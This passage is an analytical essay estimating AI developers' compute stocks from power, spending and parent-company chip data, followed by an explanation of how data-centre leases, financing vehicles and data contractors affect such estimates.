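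Anthropic's prospectus has since provided evidence on the timing. Tom's Hardware puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts it at $7.33 billion for the whole year. A smooth curve through these two figures rises from an annual rate of $3.1 billion at the start of the year to $14.3 billion at the end. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports spending of $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 382 per cent, which implies $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The curve fits this well, giving $2.03 billion for that quarter. A starting rate of $3.1 billion would lower the estimate for the end of 2024 to about 182,000 H100e, still well inside the interval.

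### OpenAI's spending as a check on its power

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate that OpenAI's total compute was 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. This estimate is only 6 per cent below the one based on power.

Although the two estimates use different data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier version of this work, Epoch AI interpreted the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because that was consistent with the spending estimate. If it had interpreted the figure as building power, the power-based estimate would have been up to 30 per cent lower and would have agreed less well with the spending estimate.

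Estimating OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025 also requires an assumption about 2026, because there is no full total for that year yet. If spending kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate at the end of 2025 was $24.5 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A smooth curve fitted to that figure and the 2025 total of $16.3 billion gives a year-end rate of $27 billion a year. Choosing one rate over the other changes the estimated stock of compute by about a tenth, which is less than the uncertainty about price.

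The methods disagree more for the end of 2024. The power estimate is 384,000 H100e (interval 276,000 to 485,000), and the spending estimate is 506,000 (interval 297,000 to 773,000). Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at that date, whereas the spending estimate depends on assumptions about the year-end rate.

Timing is probably not the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. If the stock grew smoothly from there to 384,000, it averaged about 213,000 during 2024. At that average, the full year's bill works out to $3.64 per H100e-hour, far above the market price at the time. The same calculation for 2025 gives an unremarkable $2.07. So either OpenAI paid unusually high prices in 2024 or the power estimate for that year is too low.

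Both may be partly true. If the real capacities were at the top of their rounding ranges, 0.25 and 0.65 gigawatts, the price would fall to about $3.20, close to what renters paid for an H100 in 2023, when OpenAI may have signed some of its contracts. The reported bill could also include costs other than chips.

The disagreement has little effect on estimates of OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025, but it considerably affects estimates of the growth rate. During 2025 the stock grew 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Taking the 2024 figure from spending and the 2025 figure from power would give 3.4-fold. An estimator should use the same method for both years where the data allow it.

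The chip stock also gives a rough estimate of total operations. If OpenAI's stock grew smoothly during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e. At 30 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, those chips would have performed 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations over the year, or half as many at 15 per cent. According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development. Research and development would then have used 4 to 8 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 8 to 17 times as many as the largest known training run.

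### Conflicting evidence on Anthropic

For Anthropic, Epoch AI has to start from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors, and its median estimate of Anthropic's power is 1,377 megawatts. It assumes, from the size of Amazon's Project Rainier data centres, that Trainium2 chips drew about 52 per cent of this power. Trainium2 chips supply 754 H100e per megawatt, and the Nvidia and Google chips that make up the rest supply about 977. The weighted average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

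The assumed mix of chips has little effect. Raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the median only from 1.3 to 1.11 million. The power figure matters much more, and it fits poorly with the two companies' spending. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its power was about 74 per cent of OpenAI's, which implies almost 1.8 times as much power per dollar of reported cloud spending.

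Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, so that the annual total understates its position in December. Figures from the prospectus support this. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure spending of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this was an increase of $14.4 billion. Anthropic therefore spent $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.9 billion for the fourth quarter, an annual rate of $11.7 billion. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its annual rate in that quarter was about $22 billion. Anthropic's rate was then 53 per cent of OpenAI's for the quarter, and the two growth curves give 58 per cent on the last day of the year, so timing accounts for around half of the conflict.

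The power ratio also overstates Anthropic's computing relative to OpenAI's, because Trainium2 chips supply less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells. Measured in H100e, Anthropic's estimated stock is 68 per cent of OpenAI's. This small correction brings the two kinds of evidence closer.

The remaining difference would disappear if Anthropic paid 15 to 22 per cent less than OpenAI for each H100e-hour. This is plausible because SemiAnalysis estimates that the latest version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Cloud companies may keep some of that saving as profit, and Anthropic was also using older chips in 2025, but part of the saving would be enough to explain the difference.

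Differences in accounting do not resolve the conflict. Anthropic's bill includes the computing for Claude services that cloud companies sell, roughly 10 per cent of its total, while OpenAI's bill leaves out the equivalent machines at Microsoft. Removing that 10 per cent would lower the spending ratio to 38 per cent. This would make the conflict worse, or leave it unchanged if OpenAI had counted the machines at Microsoft in the 1.4 gigawatts.

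OpenAI may have compared the IT power of its own computers with the total power of Anthropic's buildings. If Anthropic's buildings drew 1.3 times as much power as the computers in them, its IT power was about 1.08 gigawatts, or 57 per cent of OpenAI's. That would match the spending evidence if both companies paid the same prices for compute, and Anthropic would have had about 930,000 H100e. The lower end of Epoch AI's range, 1.0 gigawatts, allows for most of this risk, but no public evidence shows whether OpenAI made the comparison this way.

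OpenAI may also have been wrong about Anthropic's capacity. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) describes the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" and told investors that OpenAI was ahead and pulling further away. Quartz (2026) notes that both companies were moving towards stock-market listings at the time, so OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity. But correcting for that bias would raise Anthropic's power above 1.4 gigawatts and make the conflict with spending larger, so bias is a poor explanation. An honest mistake could have made the figure too high or too low.

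Anthropic's spending can also be used to estimate its compute directly at the end of 2025. Long contracts for Nvidia chips cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, the fourth-quarter spending rate of $11.7 billion a year would pay for 0.83 to 1.03 million H100e, and the year-end rate of $14.3 billion a year would pay for 1.02 to 1.26 million. Cheaper custom chips would raise these numbers. The spending evidence is compatible with Epoch AI's median but fits the lower half of its interval better, and about one million H100e is a reasonable estimate from both sources.

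This dispute makes little difference to estimates of Anthropic's growth rate. Epoch AI's estimates rise 5.7-fold in 2025, but the starting figure is based on spending and the ending figure on power. Using the prospectus's growth curve for both dates, and a price that falls from $1.95 to $1.45, gives a rise of about 6.2-fold. Either way, Anthropic's stock of compute probably grew faster than OpenAI's.

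### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind uses chips that its parent company owns and shares among many businesses. An estimate of its compute has to start from Google's stock of chips, subtract those not yet running, and then assign DeepMind a share of the rest. That share includes the compute used to run its Gemini models for Google's customers.

| Input | Median | 90% range | Basis |
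|---|---|---|---|
| Google's stock, end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimated from chip sales |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed lag, with little direct evidence |
| Google Cloud's share of compute | 50% | 45–55% | Statement by Google's finance chief |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess |

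The operating stock is about 3.42 million H100e. DeepMind's share is 46 per cent, the average of 35 and 57 per cent, with a range from 32 to 67 per cent. Multiplying the stock by this share gives 1.58 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million. DeepMind would have had as much compute as OpenAI if its share were 51 per cent, so we can't tell from these estimates which had more.

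The share of the stock in operation depends on the deployment lag and on how fast the stock grows. Google's stock grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so if growth was smooth, it was at 72 per cent of its year-end level one quarter earlier. Epoch AI bases its range of lags partly on CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months and later cut it to weeks.

Applying one typical lag to every chip can also misstate the share of chips in use. Suppose a company's stock of chips triples each year, and two-thirds of new chips wait a year in storage while the rest start at once. About 56 per cent of the chips are running, but a uniform lag of one year would give 33 per cent.

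Only one of the remaining inputs, the split between Google Cloud and everything else, comes from Google, and its finance chief did not say whether she meant power, money or computing speed. The two shares for DeepMind are guesses with some evidence behind them. Epoch AI limits the cloud share by reasoning that businesses used Gemini less than they used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so serving them took fewer than a million H100e. For the other half, it notes that SemiAnalysis assigned about 40 per cent of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training. That would be 80 per cent of the half outside Google Cloud, leaving only a fifth for search, advertising and the consumer versions of Gemini. SemiAnalysis's estimate is probably too high if the finance chief's statement is right.

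Google's accounts provide another weak check. The company reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mainly of shared AI research, and the annual rate was probably $15 to $20 billion by December. If half of that went to computing at $1 per H100e-hour, it would pay for about a million H100e for research alone. But Google doesn't publish the share spent on computing or the hourly cost, and Epoch AI thinks the result may be too high.

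Epoch AI has no statement about Google Cloud's share for the end of 2024, so it assumes that DeepMind had 25 to 75 per cent of the total, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". Its median estimate for DeepMind is 420,000 H100e. DeepMind's compute therefore appears to have grown 3.8-fold in 2025, but almost all of that growth comes from Google's operating stock, which grew 3.6-fold. The assumed share barely changed, from 44 to 46 per cent, so the estimate would not reflect any shift of Google's chips towards or away from DeepMind.

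The same approach puts Meta Superintelligence Labs at just under one million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval from 606,000 to 1.64 million. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI assigns 52 per cent of them to the laboratory, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Systems that choose posts and advertisements use much of the rest. Meta doesn't publish this split, and Epoch AI calls its own figure "vibe-sy".

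### Which method to use

The choice depends on what the developer, its parent company or its suppliers have disclosed.

| What is available | Method | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end power, one main chip supplier | Megawatts × H100e per megawatt, using the supplier's sales mix | IT or building power; age of the chips | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Year-end power, several types of chip | The same, weighted by each type's share of power | Reliability of the power figure | Anthropic, 2025 |
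| Spending for two consecutive years | Run-rate formula, then divide by price × 8,760 hours | Growth within the year; price paid | Anthropic, 2024 |
| Spending by quarter or half-year | Fit a curve or annualise the last quarter, then divide as above | Price paid | Anthropic, 2025, as a check |
| Spending for a single year | Divide by price × 8,760 hours | Gives the average stock for the year, which is too low for December if spending is growing | None here |
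| Only the parent company's stock | Stock × share in operation × laboratory's share | Laboratory's share, often a guess | Google DeepMind, Meta |
| The developer's own data centres | Add up the chips at each site | Misses capacity rented elsewhere | SpaceX's AI laboratory |
| Both power and spending | Use power for the level and calculate the price that spending implies | Shared assumptions can make the two agree | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 |

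## How leases and financing vehicles keep spending off the accounts

A spending-based estimate works only if some company records the spending at about the time the chips start running. A company that leases equipment or buildings records the spending over several years, and the owner is often a private financing vehicle that may not publish accounts.

### When leases and vehicles reach the balance sheet

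The newsletter writer Sean (2026) explains in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that a lease commences at handover, which for a data centre usually means a finished building with working power and cooling. The tenant then records a lease liability equal to the present value of the payments it owes, and an asset of similar size for its right to use the building. Until then, it discloses only the undiscounted total of the future payments in a note to its accounts.

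The size of the liability depends on how long the company assumes the lease will last. The rating agency Moody's (2026) describes the US rule in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*. A company includes the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 per cent. This made little difference when data-centre leases ran for 10 to 15 years. Cloud companies now want shorter leases with options to renew, because the equipment inside lasts only four to six years and renewing the lease usually means buying new equipment.

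Tenants often use a residual value guarantee to protect a landlord who builds a specialised data centre against their leaving early. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, the tenant pays the difference. The tenant records a liability for the guarantee only if a payment is probable, which requires both that the lease will probably end and that the building will probably be worth less than the agreed amount.

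A tenant can leave a large obligation out of its liabilities when neither of these two thresholds is met. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of renewing its lease. That is too low for it to include the renewal rent, and the 40 per cent chance of leaving is too low for it to include the guarantee. Yet after the first term, the tenant will either pay more rent or leave and perhaps pay the guarantee.

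A separate rule determines whether a company must consolidate a vehicle, that is, add the vehicle's assets and debts to its own. It must do so if it is the vehicle's "primary beneficiary", which requires both power over the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic results and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. The percentage of shares a company owns does not by itself decide this. A tenant with a 20 per cent stake would have to consolidate the vehicle if it had that power, and the building and loans would then appear in its accounts from the start of construction.

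Purchase commitments also stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Companies disclose them in the notes, but Sean (2026) warns in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that the large buyers count them differently. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts for March 2026, lists $182.88 billion of leases not yet commenced and $237.67 billion of other contracts that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, network equipment and data centres. Counting only the leases would miss more than half of the combined total. However, only $42.25 billion of the other contracts was due in the rest of 2026, and $47.65 billion in 2027.

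### The $662 billion of leases that had not begun

Moody's found that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $969 billion in undiscounted lease payments. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet commenced, up from $231 billion a year earlier, and $307 billion was for leases already running. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the whole $969 billion as data centres that companies have yet to build, which overstates the amount for future leases by almost half.

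The total has since nearly doubled. In August 2026 the Reuters journalist Murugaboopathy, in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, put it at $1.09 trillion, compared with about $285 billion of lease liabilities on the five companies' balance sheets. Microsoft had $329 billion, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $260 billion, Amazon $137 billion and Alphabet $85 billion. Sean, who writes a small newsletter, calculated that the total had reached $1.304 trillion by November, after increases of 27.5 per cent at Meta and 53.2 per cent at Alphabet in one quarter. The Meta increase is plausible because it implies a total of about $356 billion for the company, and Murugaboopathy reports that Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July alone.

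The tenants have not begun to pay rent on these leases, so none of the total is past spending. Most of it is for buildings that are not ready, so it doesn't measure existing compute either. Microsoft expects its leases to start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Meta expects its leases to start between late 2026 and 2036. The tenants will generally buy or rent the chips for these buildings separately. Amazon's total may also include leases unrelated to AI, for warehouses, offices and aircraft.

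Oracle's $260 billion lease total is far larger than a year's spending. Substantially all of it is for data centres, with leases that generally run for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over 17 years, it comes to about $15 billion a year. If Oracle discounted those payments at 6 per cent, the liability when the leases commenced would be about $160 billion. This is why Murugaboopathy warns against adding undiscounted leases to a company's debt.

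Purchase commitments are an even worse guide to computing. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley found $1.7 trillion of them at seven companies. Google's rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion in the latest quarter. Its stock of chips grew only about 3.7-fold in all of 2025, so a near-tenfold rise in commitments within months is a poor measure of how fast its computing is growing. The seven companies also include the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom. When a chip designer commits to buy memory for equipment that a cloud company has committed to buy, the total probably counts part of that equipment twice.

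### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital that would own Hyperion, a data-centre campus under construction in Louisiana. The funds hold 80 per cent of the venture and Meta holds 20 per cent. The partners agreed to pay about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, which is about $21.6 billion for the funds and about $5.4 billion for Meta. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.

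A holding company called Beignet Investor, rather than the joint venture, borrowed much of the money. According to LongPort's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*, Beignet owns part of Blue Owl's stake and issued $27.3 billion of bonds. The bonds help pay for the campus, so adding them to the development cost would count much of the same investment twice.

Meta will lease the entire campus. According to its quarterly report for March 2026 (Meta, 2026), the leases start in 2029, run for an initial four years and can be extended to a total of 20. The initial four-year terms cost about $12.31 billion. Meta also guarantees the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operation, with a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. It considers it improbable that it will have to pay under the guarantee and has recorded no liability for it.

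Meta manages the venture's construction and property but does not consolidate it. Meta argues that the venture's results depend most on decisions about finding future tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not control those decisions. LongPort's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* describes Meta's assumptions about control, the length of the lease and the guarantee as seemingly contradictory. They are not strictly inconsistent, as the example of a 60 per cent chance of renewal shows. Not consolidating the venture and not recording a liability both make Meta's balance sheet smaller, but the first relies on the importance of decisions about future tenants, which matter most if Meta leaves early, while the second depends partly on Meta not being likely to leave.

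Meta's balance sheet therefore includes its stake in the venture, worth $2.37 billion in March 2026, but not the campus itself. Part of the cost will appear there as a lease liability in 2029. At a 6 per cent discount rate, rent of $12.31 billion paid evenly over four years has a present value of about $10.7 billion, or 40 per cent of the development cost. If Meta had to include all 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $35 billion. Meta puts its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, the sum of the stake, the rent, its remaining funding commitments and the full guarantee.

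The rent will never appear in Meta's capital expenditure, because Meta classifies the contracts as operating leases, which resemble ordinary rentals. Part of the $27 billion is already in Meta's accounts, however, because Meta recorded its early work on the site before the venture existed. An analyst who adds the full $27 billion to Meta's past capital expenditure will probably count that work twice.

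The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not chips, so it matters less for estimates of compute than it seems. If Meta buys the chips itself, they will appear in its capital expenditure as usual. More such deals may follow. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to transfer another $1.48 billion of data-centre assets to a third party for joint development.

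### The vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic

In Anthropic's June deal, unlike Hyperion, the financing vehicle owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a company called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders, led by funds that Apollo manages, release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

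The lenders do not all bear the same risk.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers their remaining losses up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and whatever value is left in the equipment. Their rate is 2.75 percentage points higher than A2's. That gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because part of it reflects the earlier repayment of A2 lenders.

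The chips are on the vehicle's balance sheet, not Anthropic's, unless Anthropic has to consolidate the vehicle. Anthropic should record a lease liability in steps, as each batch of chips becomes available. This liability should be much closer to the full cost than Meta's will be for Hyperion, because the five-year lease covers most of the equipment's useful life and so leaves out few later years of rent. For the same reason, the contract probably counts as a finance lease, which accounting rules treat much like a purchase on credit.

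The purchase still does not appear in Anthropic's capital expenditure. Even when a company includes leases in its capital expenditure, the amounts can appear late. Meta (2026) reports capital expenditure of $34.91 billion for the third quarter of 2026, "including principal payments on finance leases". The principal is the part of each payment that repays the cost of the asset, so a finance lease enters this measure over several years. Operating leases are never included.

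Lenders finance the buildings for Anthropic's deployment separately. Five projects have raised about $15.2 billion, as the figures from Epoch AI show.

| Site | Project sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
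| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

At each site, a project company borrows to build the data centre and then rents it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's first lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. The developer, TeraWulf, has promised to fund completion of the buildings. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the project's debt. In return for this support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

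The buildings are assets of the project companies, and a sponsor that controls its project company will include them in its own accounts. They do not appear on the balance sheets of Fluidstack, Anthropic or Google. On delivery, Fluidstack should record a lease liability. Anthropic should record one too if its contract gives it the right to use particular halls. If it only buys a service, it records the cost as it receives the service. Adding the two companies' liabilities could therefore count the same hall twice.

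Google has made similar promises for other tenants. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google's guarantees on other companies' data-centre leases rose from $16.9 billion in December 2025 to $48.0 billion in September 2026, and that it has promised a further $27.7 billion. According to Moody's, companies generally record a guarantee at its fair value when they give it, but residual value guarantees inside a lease are an exception. This probably explains why Google has shown a small liability for its guarantees while Meta shows none for Hyperion.

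These loans are a poor basis for estimating power capacity. The debt per megawatt ranges from $7.7 million to $13.3 million, perhaps because some sponsors put in more of their own money. A $1 billion loan could therefore imply anywhere from 75 to 129 megawatts. Matching the 1.43 gigawatts of building capacity to the chips in the vehicle is also unsafe, since Epoch AI gives the capacity of those chips only as more than one gigawatt.

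### How leasing changes a capital-expenditure series

Suppose a company buys $34.5 billion of racks in one year. It records $34.5 billion of capital expenditure in that year and nothing for those racks afterwards. If it leases them instead, and its payments fully repay the cost over five years at 6 per cent interest, the annual payment is

payment = $34.5 billion × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion.

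The 6 per cent rate is illustrative, but close to the average rate on the Anthropic vehicle's debt if Treasury bonds yield 4 per cent. Over five years the company pays about $41 billion, including $6.5 billion in interest. The table shows what three analysts would record for the same racks.

| Treatment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: capital expenditure | $34.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
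| Finance lease: principal payments counted as capital expenditure | $6.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating lease: rent, outside capital expenditure | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion |

Lease payments suit some estimates better than capital expenditure does because they continue for as long as the company has the chips, and so track the stock in use rather than just additions to it. An estimator can therefore apply the spending method to rent, if the price per chip-hour covers the same things as the rent.

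Dividing the payments on the Anthropic lease by a cloud price may understate the compute it supplies. The payments, $8.2 billion a year, cover equipment but not the building or electricity, while a cloud price includes all three. At a cloud price of $1.45 per H100e-hour, the payments would imply only about 645,000 H100e. If one gigawatt of TPUs supplied about a million H100e, close to the rate in Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's stock for 2025, the payments would be about $0.93 per H100e-hour.

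A gradual move from buying to leasing distorts the growth rate of a company's reported spending as well as its level. In the next example, the value of the chips a company adds doubles every year. It buys all of them at first, then leases a quarter of the new chips in year 3 and half from year 4. The leases are operating leases on the same terms as before, with a full year's rent in the first year.

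| Year | Chips added | Share leased | Capital expenditure | Growth in capital expenditure | Capital expenditure plus rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 0% | $10 billion | – | $10 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | 0% | $20 billion | 2.0-fold | $20 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | 25% | $30 billion | 1.5-fold | $32 billion |
| 4 | $80 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 1.3-fold | $52 billion |
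| 5 | $160 billion | 50% | $80 billion | 2.0-fold | $111 billion |

A forecaster who extrapolated capital expenditure at the end of year 4 would expect $53 billion of new chips in year 5, a third of the true figure. Capital expenditure leaves out the leased half of year 4's additions, which accounts for a factor of 2, and the underestimated growth rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. In year 5 the leased share stops rising, so measured growth returns to twofold, which an analyst might mistake for a sudden acceleration. Capital expenditure still covers only half of the new chips. Adding rent to it does not solve the problem, because the total combines payments for old chips with the full price of new ones.

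The distortion in the industry's total purchases is still small. *AI Credit*, an analysis by the rating agency KBRA, puts capital expenditure at seven large AI companies at $574 billion through June 2026. The Anthropic vehicle's $34.5 billion would add 6 per cent to that, and lenders are releasing the money over more than a year. The distortion is far larger for Anthropic alone, since $34.5 billion is almost twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

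### Shadow borrowing or project finance

A note on "shadow borrowing" for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) compares these arrangements to debt, but the views in it are the researchers' own. Axios reports that, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis, suppliers and data-centre developers can borrow against a large company's promises and build capacity before that company has paid anything or recorded a liability. If so, the computing capacity under construction can grow well before the company's recorded liabilities do.

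Others see ordinary project finance, in which lenders fund a separate company for each project and rely on its future income. Epoch AI uses that term for the data centres behind Anthropic's deployment. Murugaboopathy points out that the cloud companies' commitments are not hidden, and that the rating agency S&P already includes Oracle's $260 billion in its forecast of Oracle's debt. David Gonzales, one of the analysts behind the Moody's count, told Lichtenberg that the companies had no liability yet because they had not received the services that would create one, not because they had structured the deals to avoid it.

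Gonzales's explanation is convincing for most leases that have not commenced, because a liability will appear when the tenant gets the building. It is less convincing for Hyperion, where much of the possible cost lies in renewals and a guarantee that may never appear as liabilities. Moody's says it may adjust its measure of debt in such cases. For the Anthropic vehicle, most of the cost of the chips should appear as Anthropic's lease liability, but Broadcom's promise to the lenders will remain largely in the notes to the accounts.

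Disclosure in the notes helps lenders more than it helps people estimating compute. A lender can add the promised payments to a company's debts and judge whether the company can afford them. Estimating compute also requires the number and type of chips and the date they start running, but the notes usually give only a sum of money and a range of start dates that can span a decade.

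## Data work, hosted models and revenue handled by other companies

Developers also buy finished work from some companies and sell part of their output through others. A data contractor may use computing that doesn't appear in any developer's bill, and a cloud company may run a developer's model on machines the developer doesn't pay for. Developers differ in how much of the revenue from sales through other companies they record, so two developers with the same customers and chips can report very different sales.

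### What data contractors supply

Training a useful model takes material that the open internet doesn't provide. Contractors hire people to write example answers, and specialists such as lawyers and programmers to grade the model's answers. They also build environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check. One environment might be a copy of an accounting program in which the model corrects the books and a script then checks whether they balance.

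A developer normally records the full price of this work under research and development when the contractor delivers it. Some data costs may fall under other headings, such as cost of revenue when contractors check the answers that paying customers receive.

The research totals available for OpenAI and Anthropic include data purchases but don't list them separately, so they give only an upper limit on data spending. OpenAI had $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about $8 billion of that was computing. The other $11 billion covers data, salaries and everything else.

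A similar limit for Anthropic can be estimated from its operating costs. The loss figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, imply an operating loss of about $0.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Cost of revenue was $2.4 billion of this. Sales, marketing and partnerships took another $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive*. Tom's Hardware estimates that computing made up at least $5.9 billion of the remaining $11.4 billion. That leaves at most $5.5 billion for data, salaries, administration and other costs, and data work could be a tenth or half of that.

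The suppliers' revenue would be more direct evidence, but large suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are private and don't publish accounts. Even a reliable revenue figure could understate what developers paid. If a contractor charges a developer $100 and passes $70 to the experts who did the work, it might report revenue of $100 or of $30, depending on whether it treats itself as the seller of the work or as an agent. Epoch AI describes the $15 billion that Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 as a way of hiring the company's chief executive, so the sum shouldn't count as a purchase of data.

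Contractors need their own computing to host the simulated software and to run models through an environment many times, which shows whether it is too easy or impossible. The developer pays one price for the finished environment and may never learn how many chip-hours went into it. An estimate based on the developer's cloud bill or gigawatts of power therefore leaves this computing out.

### Counting work where it is done

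Government statisticians have long had the same problem with contracted research. If a car maker pays an engineering firm to develop a battery, both companies can report the cost as research. The OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to research statistics, tells statisticians to count research under the organisation that performs it and to record separately who paid. National totals include only the research each organisation performs itself, and its payments for research done elsewhere are recorded separately.

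Suppose a developer spends $400 million on its own research and pays a contractor $100 million for new environments. The contractor spends $60 million on experts, $15 million on its own staff and $10 million on rented computing, and keeps $15 million as profit.

| Measure | Developer | Contractor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in each company's own accounts | $500 million | $85 million | $585 million |
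| Research performed | $400 million | $85 million | $485 million |
| Of which the developer paid for | $400 million | $85 million | $485 million |
| Payments for research done elsewhere | $100 million | $0 | Not added |

The $585 million counts the contractor's work twice. The right total depends on the purpose. It is $485 million for estimating the resources that went into the research, and $500 million for estimating what the developer has to finance. The $15 million difference is the contractor's profit.

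The manual applies this treatment only if the contractor's work is itself research, which must be new, creative and uncertain in its outcome. Designing an unfamiliar type of environment could meet that standard, but routine labelling probably would not. If it doesn't, the developer counts the full price of the labelling as a purchased service within its own research, and the contractor reports no research. The total would then be $500 million, still with no double counting.

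The same rule works for computing. At $2 per H100e-hour, the contractor's $10 million pays for 5 million hours, or about 570 H100e running all year. At 30 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act, but 570 H100e is only 0.06 per cent of the 900,000 or so that OpenAI had on average in 2025.

An estimator should add these chip-hours only if the contractor rented the chips itself. If the contractor spent the $10 million on access to the developer's own model, the work ran on the developer's chips and is already counted in the developer's total as inference for a customer. If it used a rival's model, the computing is counted in the rival's total.

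For the largest developers, the missing amount is probably small. If a quarter of OpenAI's $11 billion went to contractors and they spent a tenth of that share on computing, the omission would be $275 million, less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's reported cloud bill. If all $11 billion had gone to contractors, the omission would still be under 7 per cent. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and it may be too low for contractors that mainly build environments, since testing environments takes far more computing than collecting human answers.

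### Gross and net revenue

Much more can be left out when a partner hosts inference. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic still records the customer's full payment as revenue (known as gross booking) and the fee as a sales and marketing cost. Anthropic also pays for the computing.

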